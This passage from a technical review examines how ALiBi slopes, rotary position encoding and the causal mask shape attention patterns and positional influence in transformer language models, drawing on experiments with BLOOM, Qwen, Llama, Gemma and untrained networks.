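That may be true, but the slopes alone would produce much the same pattern. If content scores are equal and the linked word is 3 tokens back, a head with slope 1/4 gives it a weight of 0.104 and a head with slope 1/16 gives it 0.050. The order reverses at about 7 tokens, and at 10 tokens back the steeper head gives 0.018 and the gentler one 0.032. Verbs tend to be close to their subjects and objects, while pronouns often refer to words further back. A model that had learned no grammar could therefore show a "subject head" and a "pronoun head" in the expected places.

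One way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare the weight a head gives a pronoun's antecedent with the weight it gives other words at the same distance. The averages Clark and colleagues report don't include this comparison. Their reading-time results are better evidence that the range of slopes affects the model, because for those results they changed the slopes and measured the effect.

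### Attention weights that round to zero

In August 2026, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues pointed out in *When Attention Goes Blind* that steep ALiBi heads have a hard limit as well as a soft one. A computer can't store arbitrarily small positive numbers, so once a score falls far enough below the highest in its row, its exponential in the softmax rounds to exactly zero, which is called underflow. A penalty that keeps growing with distance must eventually cause this, regardless of the text.

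With content scores at zero, the steepest of 16 heads reaches this point 124 tokens back, and the gentlest 22,358 tokens back. Both distances correspond to a penalty of about 87.3, where the usual number formats begin to lose precision. The paper's threshold for rounding to zero in bf16, a 16-bit format common in training, is 92.2, which would put the steepest head's limit at 131 tokens. Raising a content score by 10 points extends the steepest head's range by 14 tokens and the gentlest head's by 2,560.

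Schröder and colleagues report that 36.6% of the entries in a layer of 16 heads are blind at a distance of 2,048 tokens. That figure matches the last row of each attention map, averaged over the heads. Earlier rows have fewer distant tokens to lose, so the average share across a whole 2,048-token map is about 29%. The steepest head's share across the whole map is 88.3%. Nine of the 16 heads can't cover the full 2,048 tokens.

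The researchers looked for the effect in three trained models, BLOOM with 560 million parameters and Falcon-RW and MPT with 7 billion each. Falcon-RW has more heads than this BLOOM model and a steeper first slope, so its limit begins at 95 tokens. MPT's code caps the penalty, apparently for an unrelated reason. On 32,000 English documents of up to 8,192 tokens, the share of zeroed weights closely followed the calculated curve, but perplexity showed no apparent connection with that share. Perplexity rose slowly, then spiked from about 1.5 times the training length, and the test couldn't separate the effect of underflow from the effect of unfamiliar text lengths.

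To separate them, Schröder and colleagues trained 148-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, with a context of 2,048 tokens and three runs per design. With "steep" slopes, every head becomes blind at a distance between 128 and 512 tokens. With "safe" slopes, this distance is between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, so almost nothing underflows during training. With "wide" slopes, it ranges from 16 to 4,096 tokens. They also tried four fixes: capping the penalty at 87, replacing the distance $d$ with $\log(d+1)$, limiting the content scores to between -50 and 50, and choosing slopes so that the blindness distance doubles from head to head.

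Two tests measured whether each model could find a password earlier in the text. The password appears twice in the passkey test, followed by repetitive filler, and once in the needle test, inside a real document. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for distances within the training length and up to twice that length. A value of 1 means that the model always found the password.

| Design | Passkey, within | Passkey, beyond | Needle, within | Needle, beyond |
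|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Steep slopes | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Safe slopes | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Wide slopes | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Penalty stops at 87 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Logarithmic distance | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Capped content scores | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Doubling distances | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
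| RoPE | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The rounding seems to do little harm. Just before a weight rounds to zero, it is around $10^{-38}$, so the value vector it multiplies already contributes almost nothing to the head's output. With equal content, the steepest head gives a token 20 places back less than a millionth of its attention. The fix that caps the penalty at 87 is the cleanest test, because it prevents underflow without changing the rest of the curve. Its results are about the same as default ALiBi's, allowing for variation between runs.

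Logarithmic distance prevents underflow, but it also greatly weakens the prior by turning the factor $e^{-md}$ into $(d+1)^{-m}$, which falls much more slowly. At a slope of 0.707 and a distance of 100, the factor is 0.04 instead of $10^{-31}$. This weaker prior probably explains the large gain on distant passkeys. The paper highlights the combination of logarithmic distance with the capped penalty, which raised the score from 0.08 to 0.79, but logarithmic distance alone reached 0.77. The cap was no longer needed to prevent underflow, since logarithmic distance had already moved the steepest head's limit from 124 tokens to about $10^{53}$.

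The safe slopes avoid nearly all underflow within the training length, but they did much worse than the default on the needle test. Their gentlest head subtracts 43 points from the score of a token 2,000 places back, while the default's subtracts 8. Schröder and colleagues conclude that avoiding blindness isn't enough. They suggest that the very gentle heads do the retrieval and that the model also needs some steep ones for local work.

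They do offer one reason an exact zero might matter. A weight of zero passes back no learning signal during training, so a steep head might never learn to use distant information. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it. Even with a nonzero weight, a signal scaled by $10^{-38}$ would be hard to detect among those from nearby tokens.

On ordinary benchmarks of common sense, question answering and language, the designs differed by only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Even the steep model, in which no head could easily reach past 512 tokens, often found passkeys further back than that. A head in one layer can copy information forward a few hundred tokens, where a head in the next layer can pick it up. A token can therefore influence the output even if its attention weight in the final token's row is zero in every head of every layer.

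### First-token heads in BLOOM

Some attention patterns in ALiBi models are the opposite of what the penalty would produce. In BLOOM models of four sizes, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, between 31% and 44% of the heads attend almost entirely to the first token. Most of these heads have high indices within their layers. One explanation is that these heads have the steepest slopes and that the ALiBi penalty has made them collapse.

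The slope formula contradicts this. The documentation of the *alibi_utils module* in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inner workings of language models, gives BLOOM's slopes as $2^{-8/n}$, $2^{-16/n}$ and so on, which matches the widely used Hugging Face code. In the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM, which has $n = 16$ heads per layer, the slope falls from 0.707 in head 0 to 0.0039 in head 15, so the high-numbered heads have the gentlest penalties.

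A steep slope wouldn't produce this pattern anyway, because the first token is the furthest from any later query and so gets the largest penalty in its row. This is harder to see in BLOOM's code, which adds $m \cdot j$ instead of subtracting $m(i-j)$, where $j$ is the position of the token that supplies information. As Schröder and colleagues explain, the two versions give the same attention weights because they differ only by $m \cdot i$, which is constant across the row. In BLOOM's version, the first token has a bias of zero and every later token has a positive bias, so the first token still has the lowest bias in the row.

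*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this with a proof that an ALiBi model doesn't concentrate attention on the first token when a text consists of one token repeated. The content scores are all equal in that case, so only the prior affects the result, and it favours the most recent token. The first-token pattern in BLOOM must therefore come from learned content scores that are high enough to overcome the penalty. This is an inference from the formula and the proof, and it doesn't explain why training produces such scores, which is a general question about attention sinks.

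The arithmetic also suggests why the pattern would appear in heads with small slopes. Suppose the last token in a 1,001-token text is to give 90% of its attention to the first, and the other tokens all have equal content terms. The first token's content term must then be 11.6 points higher than the others' at a slope of 0.0039, and about 710 points higher at a slope of 0.707. The slopes therefore affect where the pattern appears by permitting it in some heads and nearly ruling it out in others.

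An attempt to repair the 1.7-billion-parameter model also suggests that the slopes don't force heads to attend to the first token. The repair reset the affected heads' query, key and value matrices to new random values and their output matrices to zero, then trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads counted as working, up from 242. Heads also recovered when trained on ordinary web text, so the choice of data doesn't explain the result. The slopes stayed the same throughout, so if they forced a head to attend to the first token, the retrained heads should have done so too. However, the retraining was brief, and the pattern might return with more of it.

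It is much less clear whether the repair made BLOOM a better model. In a further experiment that also reset some healthy heads, perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 12.70. After about one more pass through the data, it rose above the original model's level as the model memorized the small collection of texts. Part of the improvement in the main repair came from learning the formatting of those texts. The repaired model inserted web-page markup into its answers and sometimes replied to French prompts with Python code.

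## Rotary encoding and heads that attend a fixed distance back

ALiBi's penalty favours recent tokens, and the current token most of all. A RoPE head can instead give most of its attention to the token before the current one and much less to that token's neighbours. Its attention map then shows a bright line parallel to the main diagonal, whatever the text is about. RoPE adds no bonus for any particular distance, so this preference must come from the head's queries, keys and rotations.

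### A sharp line from a sum of cosines

The tokens affect a RoPE score only through the lengths of each pair's two arrows and the angle between them. Suppose a head computes nearly the same query for every token, and nearly the same key. The lengths and angles then become constants, and the score reduces to

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_r A_r \cos\big(\varphi_r + (i-j)\,\theta_r\big)$$

where $A_r$ is the product of the two lengths in pair $r$, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Nothing on the right depends on the text. If $\varphi_r = -\Delta\,\theta_r$ for every pair, all the cosines peak $\Delta$ tokens back, and at other distances they fall out of step and partly cancel.

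For example, if a head has two pairs that turn by 1 and 0.1 radians per token, each with amplitude 5 and a peak one token back, its score at distance $d$ is $5\cos(d-1) + 5\cos(0.1(d-1))$.

| Tokens back | Score | Weight in a 6-token text | Weight in a 20-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 83.6% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 4 | -0.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
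| 5 | 1.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 5.8 | – | 0.9% |
| 7 | 8.9 | – | 20.4% |
| 8 | 7.6 | – | 5.4% |

The head picks out the previous token almost entirely because of the fast pair. One step away from the peak, the fast pair's contribution to the attention score falls by 2.3 points, while the slow pair's falls by 0.025.

But the fast pair also completes a rotation every 6.28 tokens, so its cosine is high again seven tokens back. In a 20-token text, the token at that distance gets a fifth of the attention, because the slow pair lowers its score by only about 0.9 points. At 64 tokens back, the slow pair's cosine is high again too, and the score reaches 9.93. In a 100-token text, the previous token gets 26% of the attention and the token 64 places back gets 24%. A real head typically has 64 or more pairs rotating at different speeds, so their cosines are rarely all high again at another distance.

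### Diagonal heads in three trained models

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* reports a search for such heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B. The researchers ran 500 long prompts from a benchmark, cut to 6,000 tokens each, and averaged the attention weight that each head gives to the token $\Delta$ places back:

$$\text{average of } a_{i,\,i-\Delta} \text{ over all positions } i \text{ and all prompts}$$

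If the average is at least 0.1, the head counts as diagonal at that distance. The first four tokens of each text are excluded because they attract a lot of attention for other reasons.

Attention spread evenly over 6,000 tokens would give each less than 0.0002, so 0.1 is far above an even share. It is still a loose standard for a sharp line, because the other 90% of the attention can fall on any tokens. When content is equal, an ALiBi head with a slope of 1/4 would pass at four distances (0, 1, 2 and 3), even though its attention falls only gradually with distance from the current token. Some of the heads on the researchers' lists have a similar spread. One head in Qwen's second layer passes at distances of 2, 3 and 4, with averages of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.11.

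Heads that attend one token back are common. The lists contain 39 such heads in Gemma, 50 in Llama and 86 in Qwen, spread from the first layer to the last. Only one head in Gemma, one in Llama and three in Qwen qualify as attending four tokens back.

To test whether the lines depend on the text, the researchers built another 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, drawing every token at random from the model's vocabulary. The table gives the average weight on the diagonal for eight of the heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero. The last two columns show how alike each head's queries and keys are before rotation, measured as the share of their total squared length that lies along a single direction. A share of 1 means all the vectors lie on one line.

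| Model | Layer, head | Tokens back | Real text | Random tokens | Queries | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0, 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma | 19, 13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Llama | 1, 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 |
| Llama | 14, 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | 21, 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
| Qwen | 0, 6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |
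| Qwen | 0, 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.100 | 0.813 | 0.999 |
| Qwen | 6, 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.898 | 0.919 |

For heads that attend one token back, the test is convincing. The researchers give figures for the three strongest in each model, and eight of these nine heads attend more to the previous token on random tokens than on real text. Real text seems to draw attention away from the previous token, presumably because some other words match well enough to compete with it. The weights therefore do depend on the text to some extent. Llama's head 20 in layer 1 more than doubles its weight on the previous token when random tokens replace real text.

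The evidence is weaker at three and four tokens back. In 5 of the 11 cases listed, the average falls below 0.1 on random tokens. The researchers first say a head must stay above the same threshold to pass the test, but then accept 0.05, which most of the heads reach.

Heads that attend to the current token count as diagonal at distance zero, but the random-token test also provides little evidence that they rely on position. A head that matches copies of the current token would pass too, because Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens and the current token usually appears only once in a random text of 6,000 tokens.

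The rotations cause the lines. When the researchers stopped rotating six of the 21 fastest pairs in head 26 of Llama's layer 14, the head's average weight on the previous token fell from 0.516 to 0.077. Doing the same to six pairs of medium or low speed left that weight above 0.5. This agrees with the earlier finding that positional behaviour relies on the faster pairs.

### Why the queries and keys are so alike

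The token vectors that enter these heads are far from identical. The best single direction accounts for only 17% to 46% of their squared length, and covering 95% takes at least 155 directions. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ also preserve many directions on their own. The similarity arises when the matrices act on these particular vectors. The researchers traced how this happens in the first layer, where the vectors come directly from the model's token embedding table.

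In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors lie roughly on a cone around a common axis. Each token has its own sideways component, but all share a component along the axis, and the matrices of a diagonal head amplify this shared component. Its size varies by 4% to 8% of its mean across Gemma's vocabulary and by 8% to 34% across Llama's. The component along a random direction varies by around ten times its mean.

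Qwen has a simpler reason. Its queries and keys include a learned bias, a constant vector that the head adds whatever the token is:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$$

The paper describes the token part as much larger than the biases, yet it attributes the similarity to overly large biases. The published measurements support the second statement. In every first-layer head listed, the key bias is 12 to 66 times as long as the average token part, and the query bias is 1.3 to 13 times as long. In one head, the key bias has length 467 and the average token part has length 7, so the keys are nearly identical.

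With these biases, multiplying out the score reveals the positional prior as a term, $b_Q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, b_K)$, that depends only on distance, regardless of the text. The other terms depend on the tokens and aren't negligible when the query bias is only slightly longer than the token part of the query.

This account covers only the first layer, but diagonal heads occur at every depth. In later layers, at least one of the two sets, queries or keys, usually lies close to a single direction, but the cosine formula requires both to do so. If only the queries are identical, the head can still attend more to some keys than to others because of their content. Qwen's head 15 in layer 21 has nearly identical queries, but 29% of the squared length of its keys lies outside the main direction. Its diagonal line still appears on random tokens, so the main direction must outweigh the rest.

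A compression experiment suggests that the model doesn't need some of the directions in its query and key matrices. The researchers chose the matrices that rely on few directions and removed the other directions from them. In Qwen, this cut 6.5% of all query and key parameters and left the average score on a long-text benchmark almost unchanged (37.84 against 37.80). A similar cut lowered Llama's score slightly, from 38.60 to 38.00.

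### Faint lines hundreds of tokens back

With a much lower threshold of 0.001, the search also found lines between 500 and 5,000 tokens back. The weights are tiny but several times higher than uniform attention would give. Many heads have a series of these lines. In Llama, a single head in the first layer has them at 563, 849, 1,283, 2,117 and dozens of other distances.

It is hard to think of a reason why a model would want to look exactly 2,117 tokens back. The echo in the two-pair example offers a better explanation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, derive the spacing for a head in which one pair dominates the keys. The lines repeat every

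$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_r}$$

tokens, which is simply the time that pair takes to complete a rotation. They tested this on a Qwen2.5 head with a single diagonal, whose dominant pair needs more than two million tokens per rotation. When they moved the dominant entries of the keys to a fast pair, several parallel lines appeared. Lowering the RoPE base from 1,000,000 to 100,000 moved the lines closer together, and for the pair they used, the formula gives a change from about 18 tokens to 15.

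With many pairs, an echo appears only when most of the important ones return to their starting angles at about the same time. In the Qwen lists, ten heads in layers 1, 6 and 24 attend one token back and also have a faint line 2,294 tokens back, which looks like such an echo. The two distances differ by 2,293 tokens, over which each of Qwen's seven fastest pairs makes a whole number of turns, to within about a tenth of a turn. All heads use the same rotation speeds, so the same echo can appear in otherwise unrelated heads.

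*WavePrune* (Du, Huang et al., 2026) proves that echoes are unavoidable in an endless text. If all queries are identical and all keys are identical, then for any small tolerance $\tau$, the score comes within $\tau$ of its maximum at infinitely many distances. The proof divides the possible combinations of angles into finitely many small cells. Since there are infinitely many positions, some cell must contain infinitely many of them. Moving by the distance between any two positions in that cell brings every pair of dimensions almost back to its starting angle. With dozens of pairs, the distances this argument guarantees can be extremely long, so the paper also proves a version that counts only the pairs with large amplitudes.

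They call the echoes "ghost" lines and show them in a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B. To remove them, they let each pair contribute to the attention score only up to the distance at which it completes one full rotation. This removed the ghosts and, without retraining, raised the model's average on a long-text benchmark from 35.7 to 40.0. Three other models gained between 0.5 and 1.2 points, while Llama3.1-8B lost 3.0. The ghost lines therefore didn't help most of these models and may have hurt them. But the change also removes other long-distance effects of the fast pairs, so the gain may not come only from removing the ghosts.

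### Diagonals from slowly changing vectors

Identical queries and keys aren't strictly necessary for a diagonal. Yang and colleagues prove that it is enough for both to change slowly from one token to the next. If neighbouring queries differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in length, and neighbouring keys do too, then

$$|s_{i+1,\,j+1} - s_{ij}| \le C\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$. The two scores cover the same distance, so RoPE applies the same relative rotation to both, and they can differ only through the small changes in the query and the key. The constant depends on how long those vectors are. As an example, Yang and colleagues show a Qwen2.5 head with a strong diagonal, whose queries have a self-similarity of 0.99 and whose keys have one of 0.96.

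By the theorem, scores change little from one step to the next along a diagonal, but this doesn't determine whether any diagonal will be bright or at which distance. The small changes can also add up. After 100 steps the bound is $100\,C\varepsilon$, so a line may fade or drift.

More importantly, slowly changing queries and keys, unlike identical ones, can carry content such as the topic of a passage, which stays the same for many tokens. A diagonal produced this way would depend on the text. High similarity between neighbours on ordinary text therefore isn't enough to establish a positional prior. The random-token test is more informative because it removes continuity that comes from the subject matter.

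### Independent of the prompt, but learned

The random-token results support the claim that diagonal lines are largely independent of the prompt. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* goes further and concludes that the lines are intrinsic to the model architecture. But the researchers tested all three models after training, so the test can't separate a learned preference from a built-in one.

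Several of the paper's own findings suggest that the preference is learned. Heads in the same layer share an architecture and rotation speeds and differ only in their learned parameters, yet some attend one token back, some attend two tokens back, and most have no diagonal listed. In the cosine formula, the design fixes the speeds $\theta_r$, but the amplitudes $A_r$ and starting angles $\varphi_r$ depend on $W_Q$, $W_K$ and any biases. With random weights, the starting angles are also random, and RoPE favours no particular distance.

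The paper's mathematical argument also describes a learned pattern, in a simplified transformer with two layers of one head each. The prompt lists inputs, each followed by its label, and ends with a new input whose label the model has to predict. Every token vector has one part that is the same for all tokens and another that holds the content. The researchers restrict the first head's queries and keys to the shared part, and they assume rotation speeds whose cosines add up to a narrow spike.

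The first head's query weights are zero at the start of training, so all its scores are equal and it spreads its attention evenly, with no diagonal. The theorem shows that gradient descent leads the head to put nearly all its attention on the previous token. The researchers add that if the data placed each label $\Delta$ tokens after its input instead of one, the same reasoning would give a diagonal at distance $\Delta$. The data therefore determines where the diagonal appears, even with the same architecture.

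The proof assumes that a head ignores content, by restricting what the queries and keys can use, so it doesn't explain why a head would do this. It does show that training can then turn RoPE's cosines into a sharp diagonal. Running the random-token test on untrained copies of Qwen, Llama and Gemma would directly check whether the pattern depends on training. Until someone finds the same lines in those untrained models, the evidence favours a learned positional prior, built from cosines whose frequencies are fixed before training.

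### When one head does the positional work

RoPE may also affect how many heads a model uses to process positional information. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained small six-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer to find two trigger words in a sequence and classify the distance between them. They then removed one head at a time. In the RoPE model, removing one particular first-layer head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made little difference. They call this the single-head deposit pattern, and it also appeared in an eight-layer model.

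The pattern didn't appear in the RoPE model when the task was to count trigger words, for which position is irrelevant. It also didn't appear in the model without position encoding, but that comparison is weak because the model got only 3.5% of the distance answers right and so had almost no accuracy to lose. The model with absolute position embeddings, which came second on the distance task, is a better comparison. It relied on several heads in its early layers, some much more than others.

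Gu and colleagues argue from an analysis of the gradients that the concentration is inherent in RoPE. Once one head has a small lead in learning the task, it receives a stronger training signal, and the lead grows. But their experiments show that the concentration can move or disappear. When they added absolute position embeddings to the RoPE model, it moved up from the first layer. When they applied RoPE to only some of the heads, it sometimes formed in the second or third layer. It disappeared when each head computed part of its score with rotation and part without. That model scored lower than plain RoPE on the distance task (88.3% against 92.6%) but higher on the counting task (97.4% against 69.4%).

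One head may be all this task needs. In another experiment, a model with RoPE in one or two heads did nearly as well as one with RoPE in every head. Language models have many more uses for position, and in Qwen, 86 heads throughout the network's depth attend one token back. The two studies also measure different things, since switching a head off shows whether the model depends on it, while a diagonal in its attention map shows where it attends. The critical head in the distance task has to help compare two particular words, so its attention map might not contain a diagonal.

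### Previous-token heads in induction circuits

Analyzing an induction circuit requires both kinds of evidence, because its first step, the previous-token head, attends by position but copies content. If another name replaces "Priya Raman" in the earlier example, the head still attends one token back and copies the new first name.

The simplified transformer in the training proof learns such a circuit. After the first head has formed its diagonal, each label's vector also contains the input just before it. The second head compares the new input with these copies and attends to the labels whose inputs match. The first head's attention map is the same for every prompt, but the model can't solve the task without it, because the second head would have no copies to compare with the new input.

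Testing a head on random tokens can therefore show how it chooses where to attend, but reveals little about whether the head matters. To find that out, researchers have to switch the head off, as Gu and colleagues did, or change what it copies, and then check whether the later steps still work.

Echoes can interfere with this kind of copying because attention that leaks to a distant token mixes in that token's information. Du and colleagues trained small models on number sequences in which each term is the sum of the previous four, modulo 1,000, so only nearby tokens matter. When they doubled the sequence length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the ordinary RoPE model kept 76.7% of the attention it had given to nearby tokens. A model trained with each pair limited to one rotation kept 82.8%, and its predictions on the longer sequences were much better.

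## Position bias from the causal mask before training

When a network's weights are random, RoPE favours no particular distance, so only training can produce a diagonal line. But the causal mask affects even an untrained network, because it lets later tokens attend to more tokens than earlier ones can.

An untrained head has random queries and keys, so its attention scores scatter around zero without favouring any position. Under the usual scaling, their variance stays near 1, as Vaswani and colleagues calculated, so individual weights differ, although Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the scores shrink to zero in wide networks. On average, the token at position $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to each of the $i$ tokens it can attend to, a pattern called the uniform causal prior. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reaches the same value by splitting the attention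 weight into a content factor and a positional factor. Without position encoding, the positional factor comes from the mask alone and is uniform over the permitted tokens.

### An even spread that looks like a preference

When each query in a causal attention map weights all its available tokens equally, the first token's weight falls from 1 in the first row to 0.001 in the thousandth, because later queries divide the same total among more tokens. This decline makes the head seem to favour recent tokens.

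Averaging by distance produces a similar illusion. For an even head in a text of $n$ tokens, the average weight on the token $d$ places back is

$$\frac{1}{n-d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

In a 1,000-token text, this gives 0.0075 for the current token, 0.0046 for the token ten places back, 0.0026 at 100 places and 0.0010 at 999. The curve drops quickly and then levels off, much as it would for a head that had learned to favour recent tokens. It has this shape because short distances occur in every row, including the early rows, where the weights are large, while long distances occur only in late rows.

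Summing the columns of the same map gives the opposite impression. The first token receives a total weight of 7.5, the 500th 0.69 and the last 0.001. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) proves that weights pooled over all queries fall with position in this way, and finds that this helps to recover a signal when early tokens are more informative. Multiplying each weight by $i$ before averaging removes both false impressions, because a head that spreads its attention evenly then scores 1 everywhere.

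### Four tokens and two layers

A second layer turns the illusion into a real effect. Take four tokens and let every token attend evenly. After the first layer, the vector at position 1 consists entirely of the first input, the vector at position 2 is half the first input and half the second, and so on. In the second layer, the last token averages these four vectors. The first input's share in the result is

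$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right) = 0.52$$

and the last input's share is $\frac14\cdot\frac14 = 0.06$. These shares measure influence, meaning how much of each input reaches the last token through all the layers. To calculate them, one multiplies the layers' attention maps together, a method known as attention rollout.

Real transformers also carry each old vector forward through residual connections. A simple model of this makes each new vector half the old one and half the attention average. The table shows how much each input influences the last token, including in deeper networks.

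| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, no residual | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 layers, no residual | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 6 layers, no residual | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 layers, equal mixing | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 layers, equal mixing | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With two layers and equal mixing, the influences form a U-shape. A quarter of the last token's input bypasses attention in both layers, and the first token gains influence through all the indirect routes. With 24 layers, the U-shape disappears and the first token has 99.7% of the influence.

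Under a causal mask, influence accumulates at the first token because that token can attend only to itself. If we trace the last token's content backward, moving in each layer to one of the tokens the current one attends to, every step has some chance of reaching the first token, and once there we can't leave. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that in networks made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 with depth, regardless of the text. The proof allows uneven attention, but it requires bounded weight matrices and relies on softmax giving every permitted token a nonzero weight. With a sliding window, which limits each token to a few recent ones, the influence still ends up at the first token, but more slowly.

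A distance penalty delays this too. For a penalty like ALiBi's with slope $m$, the paper finds that influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back after $t$ layers. At a slope of 1/2, each layer draws on content an average of about 1.5 tokens back. After 24 layers the peak is therefore about 37 tokens back, even though each layer gives the current token the most weight.

### The same curve in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2

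Chowdhury works out the influence for a text of any length. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text, $H$ the number of layers, and 1 the value that every position would have if influence were even. Without residual connections, the influence at $x$ is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

One layer gives a flat line. Two layers give $\ln(1/x)$, which is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at nine tenths. If attention contributes a share $\alpha$ of each layer's output and the residual connection the rest, the formula becomes

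$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The sum covers every route through the network, where $r$ is the number of layers in which the route passes through attention. The term in front, a spike at $x=1$, is the contribution from the last token's own input when it bypasses attention in every layer.

No term in the sum rises with $x$, so influence falls until the next-to-last token and then jumps at the last one. The "recency" half of this U-shape is therefore a single token, and the low point is near the end of the text rather than in the middle.

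To test the formula, Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B random weights and measured how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input vectors affected the output at the last position. The rank correlation between the measurements and the formula was 0.99, but any steadily falling curve would do about as well. The Wasserstein distance of 0.02 is more informative, because it means the two curves nearly coincide when scaled to the same total.

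Removing RoPE from the untrained network left the ranking almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. This is expected because RoPE favours no distance when the weights are random. The argument doesn't extend to ALiBi, whose penalty applies from the first training step. It doesn't strictly cover GPT-2's absolute position embeddings either, but untrained GPT-2 Small and Medium produced the same kind of curve.

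The paper is less convincing about the depth of the valley. It describes the middle as a "dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$, which is about $4\times10^{-23}$ for 24 layers, but that factor comes from the formula without residual connections. With residual connections, routes that skip most attention layers give the middle much more influence. At $\alpha = 1/2$, influence halfway through the text is around $10^{-4}$ of an even share, compared with $10^{-26}$ without them. In the untrained Qwen2, the highest influence was only about 100 times the lowest.

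### What training adds

Chowdhury connects the curve to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. As evidence, Chowdhury compares the untrained and trained Qwen2 on 200 texts. The trained model's curve was also U-shaped, but its highest influence was about 1,000 times its lowest. Its final peak was also wider, covering the last 10 to 15% of the tokens.

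Training therefore made the valley about ten times deeper, so the untrained curve can't fully explain the trained one. Chowdhury concludes that standard training fails to overcome a built-in bias. But recent words also help a model predict text, so a network that started with equal influence from every position might have learned a similar curve. Distinguishing these explanations would require a network designed to start without the bias.

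The trained model had also learned to respond to content. When the researcher joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model showed sharp spikes in influence at the boundaries, while the untrained network showed none. In a separate run, similar spikes emerged within about 50 training steps, and the overall U-shape remained.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about trained models. It proves that, under mild assumptions about the attention maps, the causal mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while residual connections and recency-favouring position encodings shift it toward late ones. It also predicts the average influence curves of ten models, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE, using up to three collections of text.

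For the ALiBi models, they set all content scores to zero, leaving only the mask and the slopes. They took the balance between attention and the residual connection in each layer from the trained model. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured curves was 0.09, which means that turning one curve into the other would require moving the influence by an average of 9% of the text's length. The distance was 0.62 when they left out the residual connections and 0.60 when they gave attention and the residual connection equal weight. Equal weighting fails because, over dozens of layers, it still sends nearly all the influence to the first token, as in the last row of the four-token table.

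For Falcon-RW with 7 billion parameters, the distance was only 0.03, so the model's average influence curve is almost entirely predictable without any content scores. Herasimchyk and colleagues also rescaled the attention output in six models, and their theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. However, averaging over 1,000 texts hides most of the effect of any one text's words. The theory also relies on the layer balances that training produced, so it describes how the parts of a trained model combine, not how the model behaved before training. For RoPE, they couldn't remove content in the same way, because setting the scores to zero would also remove the effect of the rotations. They leave open whether the influence curve causes models' failures to retrieve information from the middle of the input.

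Small-scale experiments in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* suggest that training data affects whether models do worst on items in the middle of the input. The researchers trained small attention networks to find an item among eight and return its label. When the item was equally likely to be anywhere during training, only deep networks with RoPE showed a U-shape, with higher accuracy at both ends than in the middle. When it was always first or last during training, two-layer networks with RoPE or sinusoidal position vectors did worst on the middle.

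In the same experiments, the effect of depth depended on residual connections. In one test, the item appeared both first and in the middle, and only one copy had the correct label. Without position encoding or residual connections, two-layer networks did 5.9 percentage points better when the correctly labeled copy came first, and six-layer networks did 9.1 points better. With residual connections, this advantage shrank from 24.7 points to 10.7 as depth increased.

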